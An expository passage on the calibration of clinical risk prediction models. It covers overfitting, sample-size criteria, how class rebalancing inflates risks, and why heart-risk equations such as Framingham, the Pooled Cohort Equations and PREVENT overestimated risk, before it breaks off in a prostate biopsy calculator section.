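A logistic regression uses the coefficients that make the outcomes in its training data most probable, and those outcomes are partly due to chance. If the few women who developed diabetes in a small study happened to eat more calcium than the others, the calcium coefficient comes out positive even if calcium has no effect on the disease. This error, called overfitting, improves the model's ranking of the women in the training data, but for new women it raises some predicted risks and lowers others for no reason.

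Overfitted predictions are too spread out. Suppose that a model's log-odds are the correct log-odds plus an unrelated error. The calibration slope on new patients is then roughly

slope = V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of the correct log-odds between patients and E is the variance of the errors. If E is a third of V, the slope is 0.75. Extra coefficients increase E, and extra events reduce it. With a slope of 0.75 and a typical risk of 10%, a predicted 40% means a real risk of about 30%, and a predicted 2% means about 3%.

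A slope below 1 can have causes other than overfitting. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for blocked coronary arteries that was developed on 5,677 patients from 18 centres and had a slope of 0.63 among 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. With that much training data, it is more likely that the predictors had weaker effects in Innsbruck. Overfitting is easiest to isolate in new patients from the same population as the training data, because nothing else has changed.

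The usual remedy is shrinkage. The developer multiplies every coefficient by a number below 1, then resets the intercept so that the average prediction matches the event rate again. With a factor of 0.8, the coefficients of the invented surgery model (0.5, 0.7 and 1.1) become 0.4, 0.56 and 0.88. Penalised regression shrinks the coefficients as it fits the model. Ridge regression, for example, maximises the fit minus a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients, so a coefficient stays large only if it improves the fit by more than it adds to the penalty.

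Shrinkage works least well in small datasets, where developers need it most, because a small dataset gives a poor estimate of how much to shrink. Van Calster and colleagues warn that penalisation cannot remove the uncertainty of a small dataset, and say it may be reasonable not to build a model.

### How much data a new model needs

A common rule of thumb asks for ten events per predictor. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2019), in *Minimum sample size for developing a multivariable prediction model*, reject such rules and calculate the number for each model. Their main criterion is

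n = p / [(S − 1) × ln(1 − R²/S)]

Here n is the number of patients and p is the number of coefficients. S is the shrinkage the model will need, usually set at 0.9, which means the slope is expected to be about 0.9 on new patients. R² is the share of the variation in outcomes that the developers expect the model to explain, measured on the Cox-Snell scale, whose maximum depends on the event rate.

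*A study protocol for a predictive model to assess population‑based risk* gives a worked example for a planned model of adverse pregnancy outcomes. The model has 118 coefficients, the event rate is 7.6%, and the researchers expect an R² of about 0.083, which is 20% of the maximum possible. The formula gives a required sample of 12,196 deliveries, with about 927 events, or 7.9 per coefficient. For a model of venous blood clots, Riley and colleagues calculated a minimum of 23 events per coefficient. The required number falls when the predictors are strong, so no fixed ratio suits every model.

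Other criteria require a precise estimate of the overall event rate and a small difference between the model's apparent R² and its R² adjusted for overfitting. The researcher calculates the minimum sample size for each criterion and uses the largest.

The count p has to include every coefficient the developers considered, according to the abstract on the formula in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB)*. *Peripheral blood T-lymphocyte subsets provide prediction of early postoperative recurrence*, a study of lung cancer, had 23 candidate predictors, 670 patients and 136 recurrences. The researchers used the data to pick five predictors and then checked the sample size for only those five. With their R² of 0.15, the formula gives a minimum of about 275 patients for five coefficients but about 1,260 for 23. Picking predictors from the data is itself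 a form of overfitting, because a predictor that looks good by chance is more likely to be kept.

*Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models* cites a review in which 67% of studies were at high risk of bias because their samples were too small. Martin, Riley and colleagues point out that the sample size criteria limit overfitting only on average, so a model developed from a single dataset of the recommended size could still be badly overfitted.

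### Why developers rebalance, and what it does to the odds

If 1% of patients have an event, a model that classes everyone as low-risk is right 99% of the time. Ordinary models come close to this at the default threshold of 50%, because they predict a risk that high for few patients. Sensitivity (the share of patients with the event whom the model classes as high-risk) is therefore near zero, and the developer concludes that the model has failed to learn the rare class.

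Logistic regression maximises the probability of the observed outcomes, without any threshold, and its average prediction on the training data equals the event rate. *Addressing Class Imbalance in Low Birth Weight Prediction* repeats the common but incorrect explanation that logistic regression minimises the overall classification error and so favours the larger class. The larger class is favoured because a 50% threshold is applied to the predictions.

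Developers nevertheless change the data, in one of four common ways:

- Random undersampling discards patients without the event until the two groups are equal.
- Random oversampling duplicates patients with the event.
- SMOTE invents patients with the event. It takes a real one, picks one of the most similar others (usually from the nearest five), and places a new patient at a random point on the line between them.
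- Class weights leave the data alone but make each event count for more in the fitting.

Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) report in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* that SMOTE alone had 34,416 citing works by November 2026. None of the 71 empirical studies they examined reported a measure of calibration.

The damage is easy to derive. By Bayes' rule,

odds of the event = (events / non-events) × (likelihood ratio)

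where the likelihood ratio is how much more common a patient's characteristics are among people with the event than among people without it. Random undersampling discards non-events regardless of their characteristics, so the likelihood ratio stays the same. But at an event rate of 10%, the ratio of events to non-events goes from 1/9 to 1. Everyone's odds become nine times too high.

| True risk | True odds | Odds × 9 | Risk after balancing |
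|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.091 | 8% |
| 5% | 0.053 | 0.47 | 32% |
| 10% | 0.11 | 1 | 50% |
| 20% | 0.25 | 2.25 | 69% |
| 40% | 0.67 | 6 | 86% |

Multiplying the odds by 9 adds ln 9, or 2.20, to every log-odds. The ranking and the AUROC stay the same and the slope stays at 1, but the calibration intercept becomes −2.20. Subtracting 2.20 from every log-odds corrects this. For other event rates, the number to subtract is the natural logarithm of the ratio of non-events to events in the original data.

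Random oversampling and class weights have the same effect in a logistic regression, since giving an event a weight of nine is the same as including nine copies of it. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* describes a suicide model with weights of 124/125 for people who died and 1/125 for people who did not, and notes that the effect of the weights is visible in the model's calibration curves. Weights like these multiply the odds by 124, which turns a true risk of 5% into 87%.

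### Simulations and real patients

Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, tested the effects of rebalancing on ordinary and ridge logistic regression. They simulated 24 scenarios with 2,500 or 5,000 patients, 3 to 24 predictors, and event rates of 1%, 10% or 30%. In each of 2,000 runs per scenario, they trained models on the original data and on versions balanced by undersampling, oversampling or SMOTE, then tested them on 100,000 new patients. Balancing never raised the median AUROC. The median calibration intercept was between −0.05 and 0.03 without balancing and strongly negative with it.

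They also built models on 2,695 premenopausal women with ovarian tumours and tested them on 674 others. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, did the same kind of comparison on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients in total. Where the model fitted well without balancing, the arithmetic predicts the error closely:

| Data | Event rate | Intercept expected from the arithmetic | Intercept after balancing |
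|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated (van den Goorbergh and colleagues) | 1% | −4.60 | −4.5 or lower |
| Simulated (van den Goorbergh and colleagues) | 10% | −2.20 | −2.1 or lower |
| Simulated (van den Goorbergh and colleagues) | 30% | −0.85 | −0.7 or lower |
| Ovarian cancer (van den Goorbergh and colleagues) | 19% | −1.44 | −1.32 to −1.50 |
| Coronary disease, logistic regression (Andersen and colleagues) | 11% | −2.08 | −2.05 to −2.12 |
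| Diabetes, neural network (Andersen and colleagues) | 14% | −1.82 | −1.47 to −1.83 |

The outlier, −1.47 for the neural network, came from SMOTE, which also cut that model's slope from 0.91 to 0.62.

Balancing can also cause overfitting. In the simulations with 2,500 patients and a 1% event rate, undersampling left about 25 patients with the event and 25 without, to fit a model with as many as 24 predictors. Ordinary logistic regression then often failed to produce an answer. Oversampling and SMOTE gave calibration slopes below 1.

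Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, extended the work to support vector machines, random forests and boosted trees. They combined six algorithms with four corrections and a control, which made 30 models, and tested them in 18 scenarios with 2,000 datasets each. When the event rate was 20%, every correction led to overestimated risks, except that random forests trained on oversampled data stayed calibrated. In real intensive-care records, with 976 patients for training and 33,122 for testing, every corrected model overestimated the risk of death, including the random forests trained on oversampled data.

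### Repairing the probabilities, or moving the threshold

Miscalibration caused by rebalancing can often be corrected. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues re-estimated only the intercept on the original training data, which nearly eliminated the median error in the overall level of predicted risk. The same step left the calibration slopes uncorrected in Carriero and colleagues' models. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, found that the arithmetic correction for the changed event rate works for tree ensembles trained on undersampled data but not for those trained with SMOTE, which distorts more than the event rate. *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification* (2024) reports that random forests can still overestimate risk after correction. Recalibrating on real data is safer than relying on the arithmetic correction.

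Lowering the classification threshold is simpler than rebalancing the data. A balanced model's estimated risk reaches 50% when the true risk reaches the event rate in the training data, so the original model gives the same classification with its threshold set at that rate. In the ovarian cancer data, the original models detected about 30% of cancers at a threshold of 50%. At a threshold of 19.2%, the event rate, they performed about as well as the balanced models did at 50%. Both sets of models then had a sensitivity of 69% to 75% and a specificity (the share of benign tumours classed as low-risk) of 74% to 78%.

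The balanced model's default corresponds to a risk threshold of 19.2%, which means accepting about four false alarms per cancer. That ratio is the number of benign tumours per malignant one in the dataset, and nobody weighed harms and benefits to choose it. Surgeons who instead applied their own threshold of 30% or more to the balanced models' inflated risks would have done worse than if they had treated no one.

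The best argument for rebalancing is that it sometimes improves how well a model ranks patients by risk. Carriero and colleagues saw slight gains for support vector machines and random forests when events were rare. Intharah and colleagues cite a benchmark of 104 datasets in which SMOTE raised the average AUROC of decision trees from 0.81 to 0.88. But that benchmark included no strong ensemble methods, and when Intharah and colleagues tested random forests and gradient boosting themselves, SMOTE made no significant difference to the AUROC. Andersen and colleagues found one notable gain in their ten datasets. The AUROC for predicting low blood sugar in intensive care rose from 0.88 to 0.91, but the Brier score worsened from 0.016 to 0.118. A developer who improves ranking by rebalancing still has to recalibrate the model before anyone uses its probabilities.

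### A gestational diabetes model with its sign reversed

Both errors seem to be present in a recent model for gestational diabetes, a form of diabetes that begins in pregnancy. Pazaras, Siargkas and colleagues (2026), in *First-Trimester Gestational Diabetes Mellitus Risk Prediction with Machine Learning Techniques*, had data on 797 women in Thessaloniki, of whom 117 (14.7%) developed the condition. They trained each of ten algorithms on 637 of the women, both without oversampling and with four kinds of it, and tested them on the other 160, of whom 23 developed the condition. The best AUROC, 0.664, came from a logistic regression trained without oversampling on 31 predictors, including 22 vitamins and minerals estimated from a food questionnaire.

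The training data contained 94 events, or three per predictor. Even if the predictors explained 20% of the maximum possible variation, a generous assumption for an AUROC of 0.66, the formula of Riley and colleagues gives a required sample size of about 2,300 women. The calibration slope of 0.56 is consistent with overfitting, but its interval (0.11 to 1.09) is too wide to confirm this. A logistic regression with only the nine routine predictors had a slightly higher AUROC of 0.679.

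The calibration intercept was −1.83 (−2.41 to −1.43). A negative intercept means that the model overestimated risk, and the other results from Pazaras and colleagues confirm this. However, they interpret the intercept as underestimation and write that the average prediction was well below 14.7%.

The expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.341 requires an average prediction of at least 19%, given the event rate of 14.7%. In any group of patients, the gap between the average prediction and the event rate cannot exceed their sum, since neither can be negative. The ECE therefore cannot exceed the overall average prediction plus the overall event rate. If the average prediction were below 14.7%, the ECE would be below 0.294.

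The classification results raise that minimum. At a threshold of 44.9%, the reported sensitivity and specificity imply that the model classed 87 of the 160 women as high-risk. Their predictions add up to at least 39 expected cases, but only 18 of these women developed diabetes, and only 23 in the whole test set did. Another 29 women had predictions between 36.5% and 44.9%, so the average prediction for all 160 was at least 31%. If the model overestimated risk in every group, the average was 14.4 + 34.1 = 48.5%, and an intercept of −1.83 implies about the same figure.

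Balanced class weights could explain the reported calibration intercept of −1.83. With 543 women without diabetes and 94 with it, they would produce a calibration intercept of about −ln(543/94) = −1.75. An ordinary logistic regression on those 637 women would have an average prediction of about 15%, even with the usual ridge penalty, which does not shrink the model's own intercept. Oversampling is not the explanation, since Pazaras and colleagues list this model as trained without it.

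The 44.9% threshold also suggests that the model was trained with balanced class weights. The researchers chose the threshold that maximised sensitivity plus specificity in the training data. For a calibrated model, that threshold lies near the event rate, about 15% here, whereas for a balanced model it lies near 50%. The article does not mention class weights, so this is an inference. However, many software packages offer balanced weights as a setting, and the researchers' search picked settings by AUROC, which does not penalise inflated risks.

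The sign of the correction matters. Adding 1.83 to the log-odds to fix the supposed underestimation would turn a prediction of 50% into 86%. Subtracting 1.75 turns it into 15% and lowers the threshold of 44.9% to about 12%.

The inflated risks also make the model look less useful than it may be. Pazaras and colleagues found that it beat both treating everyone and treating no one only at thresholds between about 12.5% and 14.5%. But 21% of the women above their 44.9% cut-off developed diabetes, compared with 7% of those below it. Treating only the women above the cut-off would therefore meet Hoessly's two conditions for beating both policies at any threshold between 7% and 21%. That range is uncertain because there were only 23 cases, but the model's ranking could support decisions at more thresholds than its uncorrected probabilities do.

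## Heart-risk equations that overestimated

Several of the best-known heart-risk equations overestimated risk, in some populations by a factor of two or more. Small samples and rebalanced data cannot explain these errors, because the developers fitted the equations to thousands or millions of people at their actual event rates.

The equations give the probability that someone free of cardiovascular disease (disease of the heart and blood vessels) will have a heart attack, a stroke or a related event within ten years. Doctors use the result mainly to decide whom to offer a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. Few people stay under observation for a full ten years, so researchers usually estimate the actual risk with the Kaplan-Meier method. It calculates the risk in each short period from the people still under observation, then combines these risks.

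### Four equations and their populations

| Equation | People in the development data | Outcome within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Framingham (1991 version) | Residents of one Massachusetts town, examined around 1970 and followed for 12 years | Coronary heart disease or stroke |
| QRISK2 (2008) | Patients of general practices in England and Wales, 1993 to 2008 | Heart attack, angina, other coronary disease, stroke or transient ischaemic attack |
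| Pooled Cohort Equations (2013) | Several US cohorts, including Framingham, first examined between the late 1960s and about 1990 | Heart attack, death from coronary disease, or stroke |
| PREVENT (2023) | 3.3 million Americans in research cohorts and health records, 1992 to 2017 | The same events, plus heart failure |

Researchers have derived several heart-risk scores from the Framingham Heart Study, which began in 1948. NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance in England, adjusted the 1991 version for British use. *Predicting cardiovascular risk in England and Wales* (2008) describes QRISK2, a British alternative developed from the records of 531 general practices.

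The American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association published the Pooled Cohort Equations with their 2013 guidelines. The participants had first been examined at least two decades earlier, so any fall in heart disease since then would have made the equations overestimate risk from the start. The American Heart Association's PREVENT equations use more recent data, include kidney function, and allow for deaths from other causes. Kastrati, Alexandri and colleagues (2026), in *Independent external validation and head-to-head comparison*, report that PREVENT's developers tested the equations on another 3.3 million people and found calibration slopes of 1.03 for women and 0.95 for men.

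### Two million British patients

Collins and Altman (2012) report the largest test of Framingham in Britain in *Predicting the 10 year risk of cardiovascular disease in the United Kingdom*. They compared NICE's version of Framingham with QRISK2 in the records of 2,084,445 people aged 30 to 84 at 364 general practices. The records ran from 1994 to 2008, and nobody had cardiovascular disease or a statin prescription at the start. During follow-up, 93,564 people had a first cardiovascular event.

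QRISK2's predictions were close to the actual risk in every tenth of the population except the one at highest risk. Framingham's predictions for men aged 35 to 74 were about five percentage points too high at every age. For women, the actual risk curved upwards with age, but Framingham's predicted risk rose in a straight line.

The two equations ranked patients almost equally well. The AUROC for men was 0.771 with QRISK2 and 0.750 with Framingham, and for women it was 0.802 and 0.776. (Van Calster and colleagues, who used this comparison in 2019 to show why calibration matters, set the women's 0.776 for Framingham beside the men's 0.771 for QRISK2, which makes Framingham look like the better ranker. It was not.)

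At NICE's threshold of 20%, Framingham would have flagged 206 of every 1,000 men as high-risk, and QRISK2 110. Other thresholds show how much of that difference is a matter of level:

| Men aged 35–74, per 1,000 | Flagged | Events among those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| QRISK2 at 20% | 110 | 18 |
| QRISK2 at 15% | 191 | 27 |
| Framingham at 20% | 206 | 27 |
| QRISK2 at 10% | 309 | 38 |
| Framingham at 15% | 322 | 36 |

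A 20% threshold on Framingham performs nearly the same as a 15% threshold on QRISK2, and 15% on Framingham nearly the same as 10% on QRISK2. A doctor using Framingham with a 20% threshold was in effect using a threshold of about 15%. The event counts are lower than ten-year counts would be because they cover only each man's follow-up, which had a median of under six years.

QRISK2 had one advantage in the comparison, because its developers had used a separate but similar database, with records from the same country and almost the same years. Collins and Altman therefore showed that QRISK2 transferred to other British practices, but could not show that it would stay calibrated after 2008. Both equations depended on imputed cholesterol values for about 78% of patients.

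If general practices failed to record some events, QRISK2 would have been fitted to a rate that was too low and looked well calibrated, while Framingham would have looked worse calibrated than it was. *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms* mentions that linking practice records to hospital records increased the number of events found, which is some reason to suspect that this happened.

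Framingham did better in one older British cohort. SABRE recruited people of European, South Asian and African Caribbean origin in west London around 1990. According to *Ethnicity and prediction of cardiovascular disease*, Framingham classed 1,025 people as high-risk, and 24% of them had an event. QRISK2 classed 683 as high-risk, and 28% had an event. Both rates are above the 20% threshold, and both equations underestimated risk in European and South Asian women. However, only nine of the 107 African Caribbeans whom Framingham classed as high-risk had an event. The cohort's early date fits the idea that Framingham was more accurate in 1990 than in 2008, but its ethnic mix was very different from that of Collins and Altman's patients, so the date may not be the reason.

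### The Pooled Cohort Equations in volunteers and in a health system

*An analysis of calibration and discrimination among multiple cardiovascular risk scores* (DeFilippis, Young, Carrubba and colleagues, 2015) tested the Pooled Cohort Equations and four other scores in the Multi-Ethnic Study of Atherosclerosis (MESA), which recruited volunteers from six American communities between 2000 and 2002. The analysis covered 4,227 people aged 50 to 74 without diabetes, followed for about ten years. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Cardiovascular Disease Prediction Models*, a review of validation studies, reports that 42% of them were white, 26% African American, 20% Hispanic and 12% Chinese.

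Four of the five scores, the Pooled Cohort Equations and three Framingham scores, overestimated risk. MDedge's *Framingham based scores greatly overstate cardiovascular disease risk* reports overestimates of 37% to 154% in men and 8% to 67% in women, which correspond to O:E ratios of 0.73 to 0.39 in men and 0.93 to 0.60 in women. The fifth, the Reynolds score, overestimated men's risk by 8% and underestimated women's by 21%.

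MESA's ten years of follow-up had ended by about the time the Pooled Cohort Equations were published in 2013. The equations therefore overestimated risk for MESA participants from the start, and later decay in calibration did not contribute. Nor could any participant have started a statin because of the equations' predictions.

Rana and colleagues, in *Accuracy of the Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Risk Equation*, tested five-year predictions on ordinary patients, using records from the health system Kaiser Permanente. Among adults without diabetes whose predicted risk was between 3.75% and 5%, 0.90% had an event, so the predictions were more than four times the observed rate. Among those with a predicted risk of 5% or more, 1.85% had an event. The AUROC was a respectable 0.74. The overestimation was similar across sexes, ethnic groups and social classes. Among 4,242 adults with diabetes,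 calibration was better but ranking was worse.

### PREVENT, counted three ways

Kastrati and colleagues tested PREVENT, QRISK3 (the successor to QRISK2) and SCORE2 (the European Society of Cardiology's equations) in UK Biobank. That study recruited about half a million British volunteers, mostly aged 40 to 69, between 2006 and 2010. The main comparison used the 302,670 participants who had all the data the three models need.

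Each model's developers had defined cardiovascular disease differently, so Kastrati and colleagues counted events by all three definitions. Over ten years, 4.2% of the men had an event by PREVENT's definition, compared with 8.5% by QRISK3's. For women, the figures were 1.9% and 4.2%.

By its own definition, PREVENT overestimated. Kastrati and colleagues summarised calibration with a straight line through group averages, on the probability scale (the slope for ADNEX was on the log-odds scale, so the two kinds of slope are not comparable). For men the line was

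actual risk = 3.0% + 0.28 × predicted risk

which turns a prediction of 20% into about 9%. By QRISK3's definition, the line was 6.1% + 0.45 × predicted risk, and a prediction of 20% meant about 15%. This was the combination whose calibration curves looked best, but the model was no better than before. It was predicting one set of events, and the researchers were counting another set twice as large, which hid part of the overestimation.

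QRISK3 also overestimated risk in UK Biobank, more because of who volunteered than because of the model. In the general-practice patients its developers had set aside for testing, QRISK3 had slightly underestimated risk, predicting events in 4.7% of women and 6.4% of men when 5.8% and 7.5% had them. UK Biobank recruited in the same country and within the years covered by QRISK3's development data, 1998 to 2015. Kastrati and colleagues suggest that people who volunteer for research are healthier than the public, while people with many entries in health records are sicker. In UK Biobank, 2.7% of participants developed cardiovascular disease, compared with 4.4% in the cohorts used to develop SCORE2, which had a similar length of follow-up.

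Part of QRISK3's overestimation may come from how risk was measured. Its developers treated people who died of other causes as if they had left the study, so in effect it predicts the risk for someone who cannot die of anything else first. Kastrati and colleagues accounted for such deaths, which lowers the observed risk, especially in older people. They also excluded everyone with incomplete data, which may have made the sample even healthier.

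PREVENT's errors have differed between groups of people. *United States Pooled Cohort Cardiovascular Disease Risk Scores in Adults With Diabetes* reports PREVENT's performance in 1,781 people with diabetes from ARIC, a long-running American cohort. The calibration slopes were 1.38 for all cardiovascular disease and 1.70 when heart failure was left out. Both are above 1, which means the predicted risks were too close together.

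### How much could drugs and missed events explain?

People in MESA or in a health system may have started preventive drugs during follow-up, and far more of them had access to statins than the people examined in Framingham around 1970. The drugs would prevent some events, making the equation seem to overestimate risk. DeFilippis and colleagues examined this explanation.

Statin use alone cannot fully explain the overestimation in men by any of the four scores. A statin prevents about a quarter of first events, the figure used in *Predictive performance of a competing risk cardiovascular prediction tool CRISK*. If nobody in the development data took statins and every man in MESA started one on the first day, a perfect equation would have an O:E ratio of 0.75, an apparent overestimation of 33%. The smallest overestimation in men among the four scores was 37%. Blood-pressure drugs and aspirin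 would add to the effect, but they were already in use when doctors examined some of the older cohorts. Rana and colleagues found similar overestimation among patients who were taking statins.

The same arithmetic applies to events that researchers missed. Follow-up would have to miss 27% of events to produce a 37% overestimation, and 61% to produce a 154% overestimation. To explain the fourfold error at Kaiser Permanente, the health system would have to have missed more than three quarters of its patients' heart attacks and strokes. Some under-recording is likely, but not on that scale.

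The healthier volunteers and the falling rates have no such limit, and either could produce most of the errors seen in MESA. If 4.4% is the right rate for the public and 2.7% the rate among volunteers, a model calibrated to the public would overestimate the volunteers' risk by 63%. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Using Framingham, ASSIGN and QRISK2*, a study of 1.8 million British patients, found that the rate of cardiovascular disease in 2010 was 0.61 times the rate in 1998, after adjustment for age and sex. A model calibrated to 1998 would therefore have overestimated risk in 2010 by 64%.

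### A falling event rate

Pate, van Staa and Emsley (2020), in *An assessment of the potential miscalibration of cardiovascular disease risk predictions*, measured how a fall in disease rates affects a model over time. They used data on 3,855,660 patients from English general practices, with linked hospital and death records, and built a model with QRISK3's predictors on those who entered the data before 2010. Its five-year risk predictions fitted these patients well but were substantially too high for patients who entered from 2010 onwards.

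They then added each patient's date of entry to the model as a predictor, so that the general level of risk could vary by calendar date. This removed most of the error. The average predicted risk for the later patients fell by about a third, from 1.28% to 0.83% in women and from 1.91% to 1.27% in men.

If statins had caused the fall, lowering the predictions would be a mistake. People would look safe because patients like them took statins, and doctors would then stop offering statins to them. Pate and colleagues tested this with a marginal structural model, which works in three steps:

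1. For every six-month period, estimate the probability that each patient would start a statin, given their health at entry and the changes in it since.
2. Give more weight to patients whose treatment was surprising in the light of those changes. In the weighted data, starting a statin no longer depends on how a patient's measured health has developed.
3. Estimate the risk that patients would have had if none of them had started a statin, with and without the date of entry as a predictor.

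Statins did not account for the whole trend, since the date still lowered the average prediction in the third step. It did so by 33.2% in women and 32.7% in men, compared with 35.7% and 33.3% in the ordinary analysis. Pate and colleagues note that the number of new statin users supports the same conclusion, because only 1% to 2% of patients started a statin each year.

The trend may not be due entirely to changes in disease. In the study of 1.8 million patients, the 2010 rate was 0.52 times the 1998 rate for events recorded by general practitioners and 0.58 times for cardiovascular deaths, but 0.94 times for hospital admissions. Deaths can fall because more people survive their heart attacks, and general practitioners can change how they record a diagnosis. But an English study found that admissions for heart attacks fell by 5% a year between 2002 and 2010. Also, most patients who entered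 Pate and colleagues' data after 2010 had just turned 25 or changed practice. They were younger and more ethnically diverse than the earlier patients, and the date of entry may be a proxy for other differences that the predictors do not capture.

QRISK's developers recalibrated QRISK2 every year on the latest data, partly because of the fall. Pate and colleagues object that a model fitted to 17 years of data still averages over those years, so its predictions reflect risk in the middle of the period, not at the end. The evidence is mixed here too, because *Age and sex specific thresholds for risk stratification of cardiovascular disease* found QRISK2 well calibrated in both men and women.

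In *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tracked the error as it grew. They drew four million people from English primary care records beginning in 2005, and used half to develop a new model and half to test it. They tested the model at each person's entry, then recalculated five-year risks one to five years later for the people who were still registered and had not had an event.

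| Years after entry | ICI, women | ICI, men | AUROC-type ranking score, women | Same score, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| 3 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.849 | 0.829 |
| 5 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.838 | 0.814 |

The model increasingly overestimated risk, which Sperrin and colleagues link to the falling rates. They call the error small, and an average gap of 0.4 percentage points is small in absolute terms, but it is more concerning relative to the low risk of a young population. Half of the people in this study were under 36 at entry, and the average five-year risk among Pate and colleagues' later patients was below 2%.

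The design also allows another explanation. When the starting point moves later, the calendar date is later, but each person has also gone longer without an event. The people who remain may be healthier than their recorded characteristics suggest, because those with unrecorded weaknesses have already had heart attacks. A model built on newcomers could then overestimate risk for the remaining people even if event rates had never changed.

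### Which errors were there on the first day

| Possible cause | When it would appear | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rates fell between the cohort examinations and publication | At publication | Overestimation in MESA, whose follow-up ended by about the time of publication |
| Rates kept falling | Grows after publication | Pate and colleagues; Sperrin and colleagues |
| Volunteers are healthier than the public | At once, but only in volunteers | QRISK3 too low in general practice and too high in UK Biobank |
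| Researchers count a different outcome | At once | Twice as many events in the same men by QRISK3's definition as by PREVENT's |
| Follow-up misses events | At once, then changes with record-keeping | More events found after linkage to hospital records |
| Patients take more preventive drugs | Partly at publication, then grows with use | Too weak to explain the errors alone |

An accurate equation can appear to overestimate risk if the study testing it enrolls healthier volunteers, measures a different outcome or misses events. If healthier volunteers were the only reason for the MESA result, the Pooled Cohort Equations could have been right for the average American.

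A single validation cannot show how much each of these causes contributed to the error, because their effects multiply and different combinations can give the same O:E ratio. Suppose falling rates cut the number of events to 0.7 of what the model expects, healthier volunteers cut it to 0.8 of that, and missed events cut the recorded number to 0.9 of that. The O:E ratio is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.50. It would also be 0.50 if the factor were 0.9 for falling rates and 0.62 for healthier volunteers, with missed events unchanged.

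These causes all mainly lower the calibration curve rather than change its shape in different ways, so more detailed calibration measures would do little to separate them. Separating them requires a second comparison in which one factor changes and the others stay the same. Comparing QRISK3 in general practice and in UK Biobank comes close to this for the effect of using volunteers, and comparing Pate and colleagues' two periods comes close for the effect of time. MESA and Kaiser Permanente differ in population, years, length of follow-up and method of finding events. The equations overestimated risk in both, so the use of volunteers can't be the only cause, but this comparison can't show how much of the overestimation it explains.

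Published explanations tend to settle on one or two causes anyway. Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Against reflexive recalibration*, list the MESA result as an example of changed behaviour, because people in the older cohorts ate more salt and trans fat. That is a reason why rates might have fallen, and it leaves the selection of volunteers untouched. For another model, which predicted chronic heart and metabolic disease and overestimated in an Australian study, they list both greater use of preventive drugs and a different definition of the outcome. (They also criticise researchers who recalibrated Framingham for other populations without asking why it had failed, an argument that returns with the prostate and sepsis models.)

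### Who is offered a statin

In Britain, the extra five percentage points of risk that Framingham predicted would have put 96 more men per 1,000 over the treatment threshold than QRISK2 did. Only nine of those 96 had an event during follow-up. If a statin prevents a quarter of events, doctors must treat 20 people with a true ten-year risk of 20% to prevent one event, or 27 people with a true risk of 15%. NICE withdrew its recommendation of Framingham in February 2010 and left doctors free to choose a risk score.

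The American overestimate was larger near the treatment threshold. Under the 2013 guidelines, doctors should consider a statin at a ten-year risk of 7.5%. That is roughly 3.75% over five years, the lower edge of the group in which Rana and colleagues found a five-year event rate of 0.90%. Over ten years, that rate would be about 1.8%. Doctors who relied on the predicted 7.5% would expect to treat about 53 people to prevent one event, but at 1.8% the number is about 220.

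Accounting for falling rates of cardiovascular disease could move even more people below the British threshold for statins, which has been a predicted risk of 10% since 2014. *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making* (2019), an earlier study by largely the same group as Pate and colleagues, added this trend to a QRISK-type model. Of the patients with a predicted risk of 10% or more in 2016, 62% of the women and 51% of the men dropped below 10%. Extrapolated to England, that is almost four million people who would no longer qualify for a statin.

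Pate and colleagues nevertheless advise against changing practice until others have reproduced the trend in a different database and found its cause. If the fall reflects less smoking or better diets, the lower predictions are right, and many people are taking statins because their risk was overestimated. If it reflects blood-pressure treatment, which Pate and colleagues did not examine, or changes in how doctors record diagnoses, the lower predictions would lead doctors to withhold statins from people whose untreated risk has not fallen.

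## Prostate and sepsis models: when hospitals record things differently

Heart-risk equations were miscalibrated partly because people's risks had changed. A model can also be miscalibrated when the patients are much the same but hospitals search more thoroughly for the disease, grade it by a newer scheme, or record less family history. All three affected a prostate cancer calculator.

A man usually has a prostate biopsy because his blood level of PSA (prostate-specific antigen) is raised. PSA is a protein that increases with prostate cancer but also with harmless conditions. The urologist removes several thin cylinders of tissue, called cores, with a needle, and a pathologist examines them. If they contain cancer, the pathologist gives it a Gleason score based on how abnormal the tissue looks, and a score of 7 or more counts as high-grade. A biopsy can cause a serious infection, and it can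 find a slow-growing cancer that would never have harmed him, so it helps to know his risk of cancer beforehand.

### A calculator from the 1990s

The PCPT risk calculator, a widely used online tool, comes from the Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial. The trial enrolled healthy, mostly white North American men with a low PSA and a normal rectal examination, screened them every year, and required a biopsy after seven years, whatever their PSA. Ankerst, Straubinger and colleagues tested the calculator on biopsies from 2006 to 2017 at hospitals in the Prostate Biopsy Collaborative Group (PBCG), an international consortium (*A Contemporary Prostate Biopsy Risk Calculator Based on Multiple Heterogeneous Cohorts*, 2018). They also built a replacement, the PBCG model, which uses age, PSA, the rectal examination, African ancestry, prostate cancer in a close relative, and any earlier negative biopsy.

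The PBCG model was fitted to 5,992 biopsies from eight North American institutions. It was tested there by leaving out one institution at a time, fitting the model to the other seven, and predicting the results at the one left out. It was then tested on 10,377 biopsies from three European hospitals. About a third of the biopsies on each continent found high-grade cancer.

| | PCPT calculator | PBCG model |
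|---|---|---|
| AUROC, North America | 0.723 | 0.755 |
| AUROC, Europe | 0.697 | 0.729 |
| Calibration, North America | Too low, by up to nearly 20 points | Somewhat too high between 30% and 50% |
| Calibration, Europe | Too low, by up to nearly 20 points | Slightly too low between 10% and 30% |
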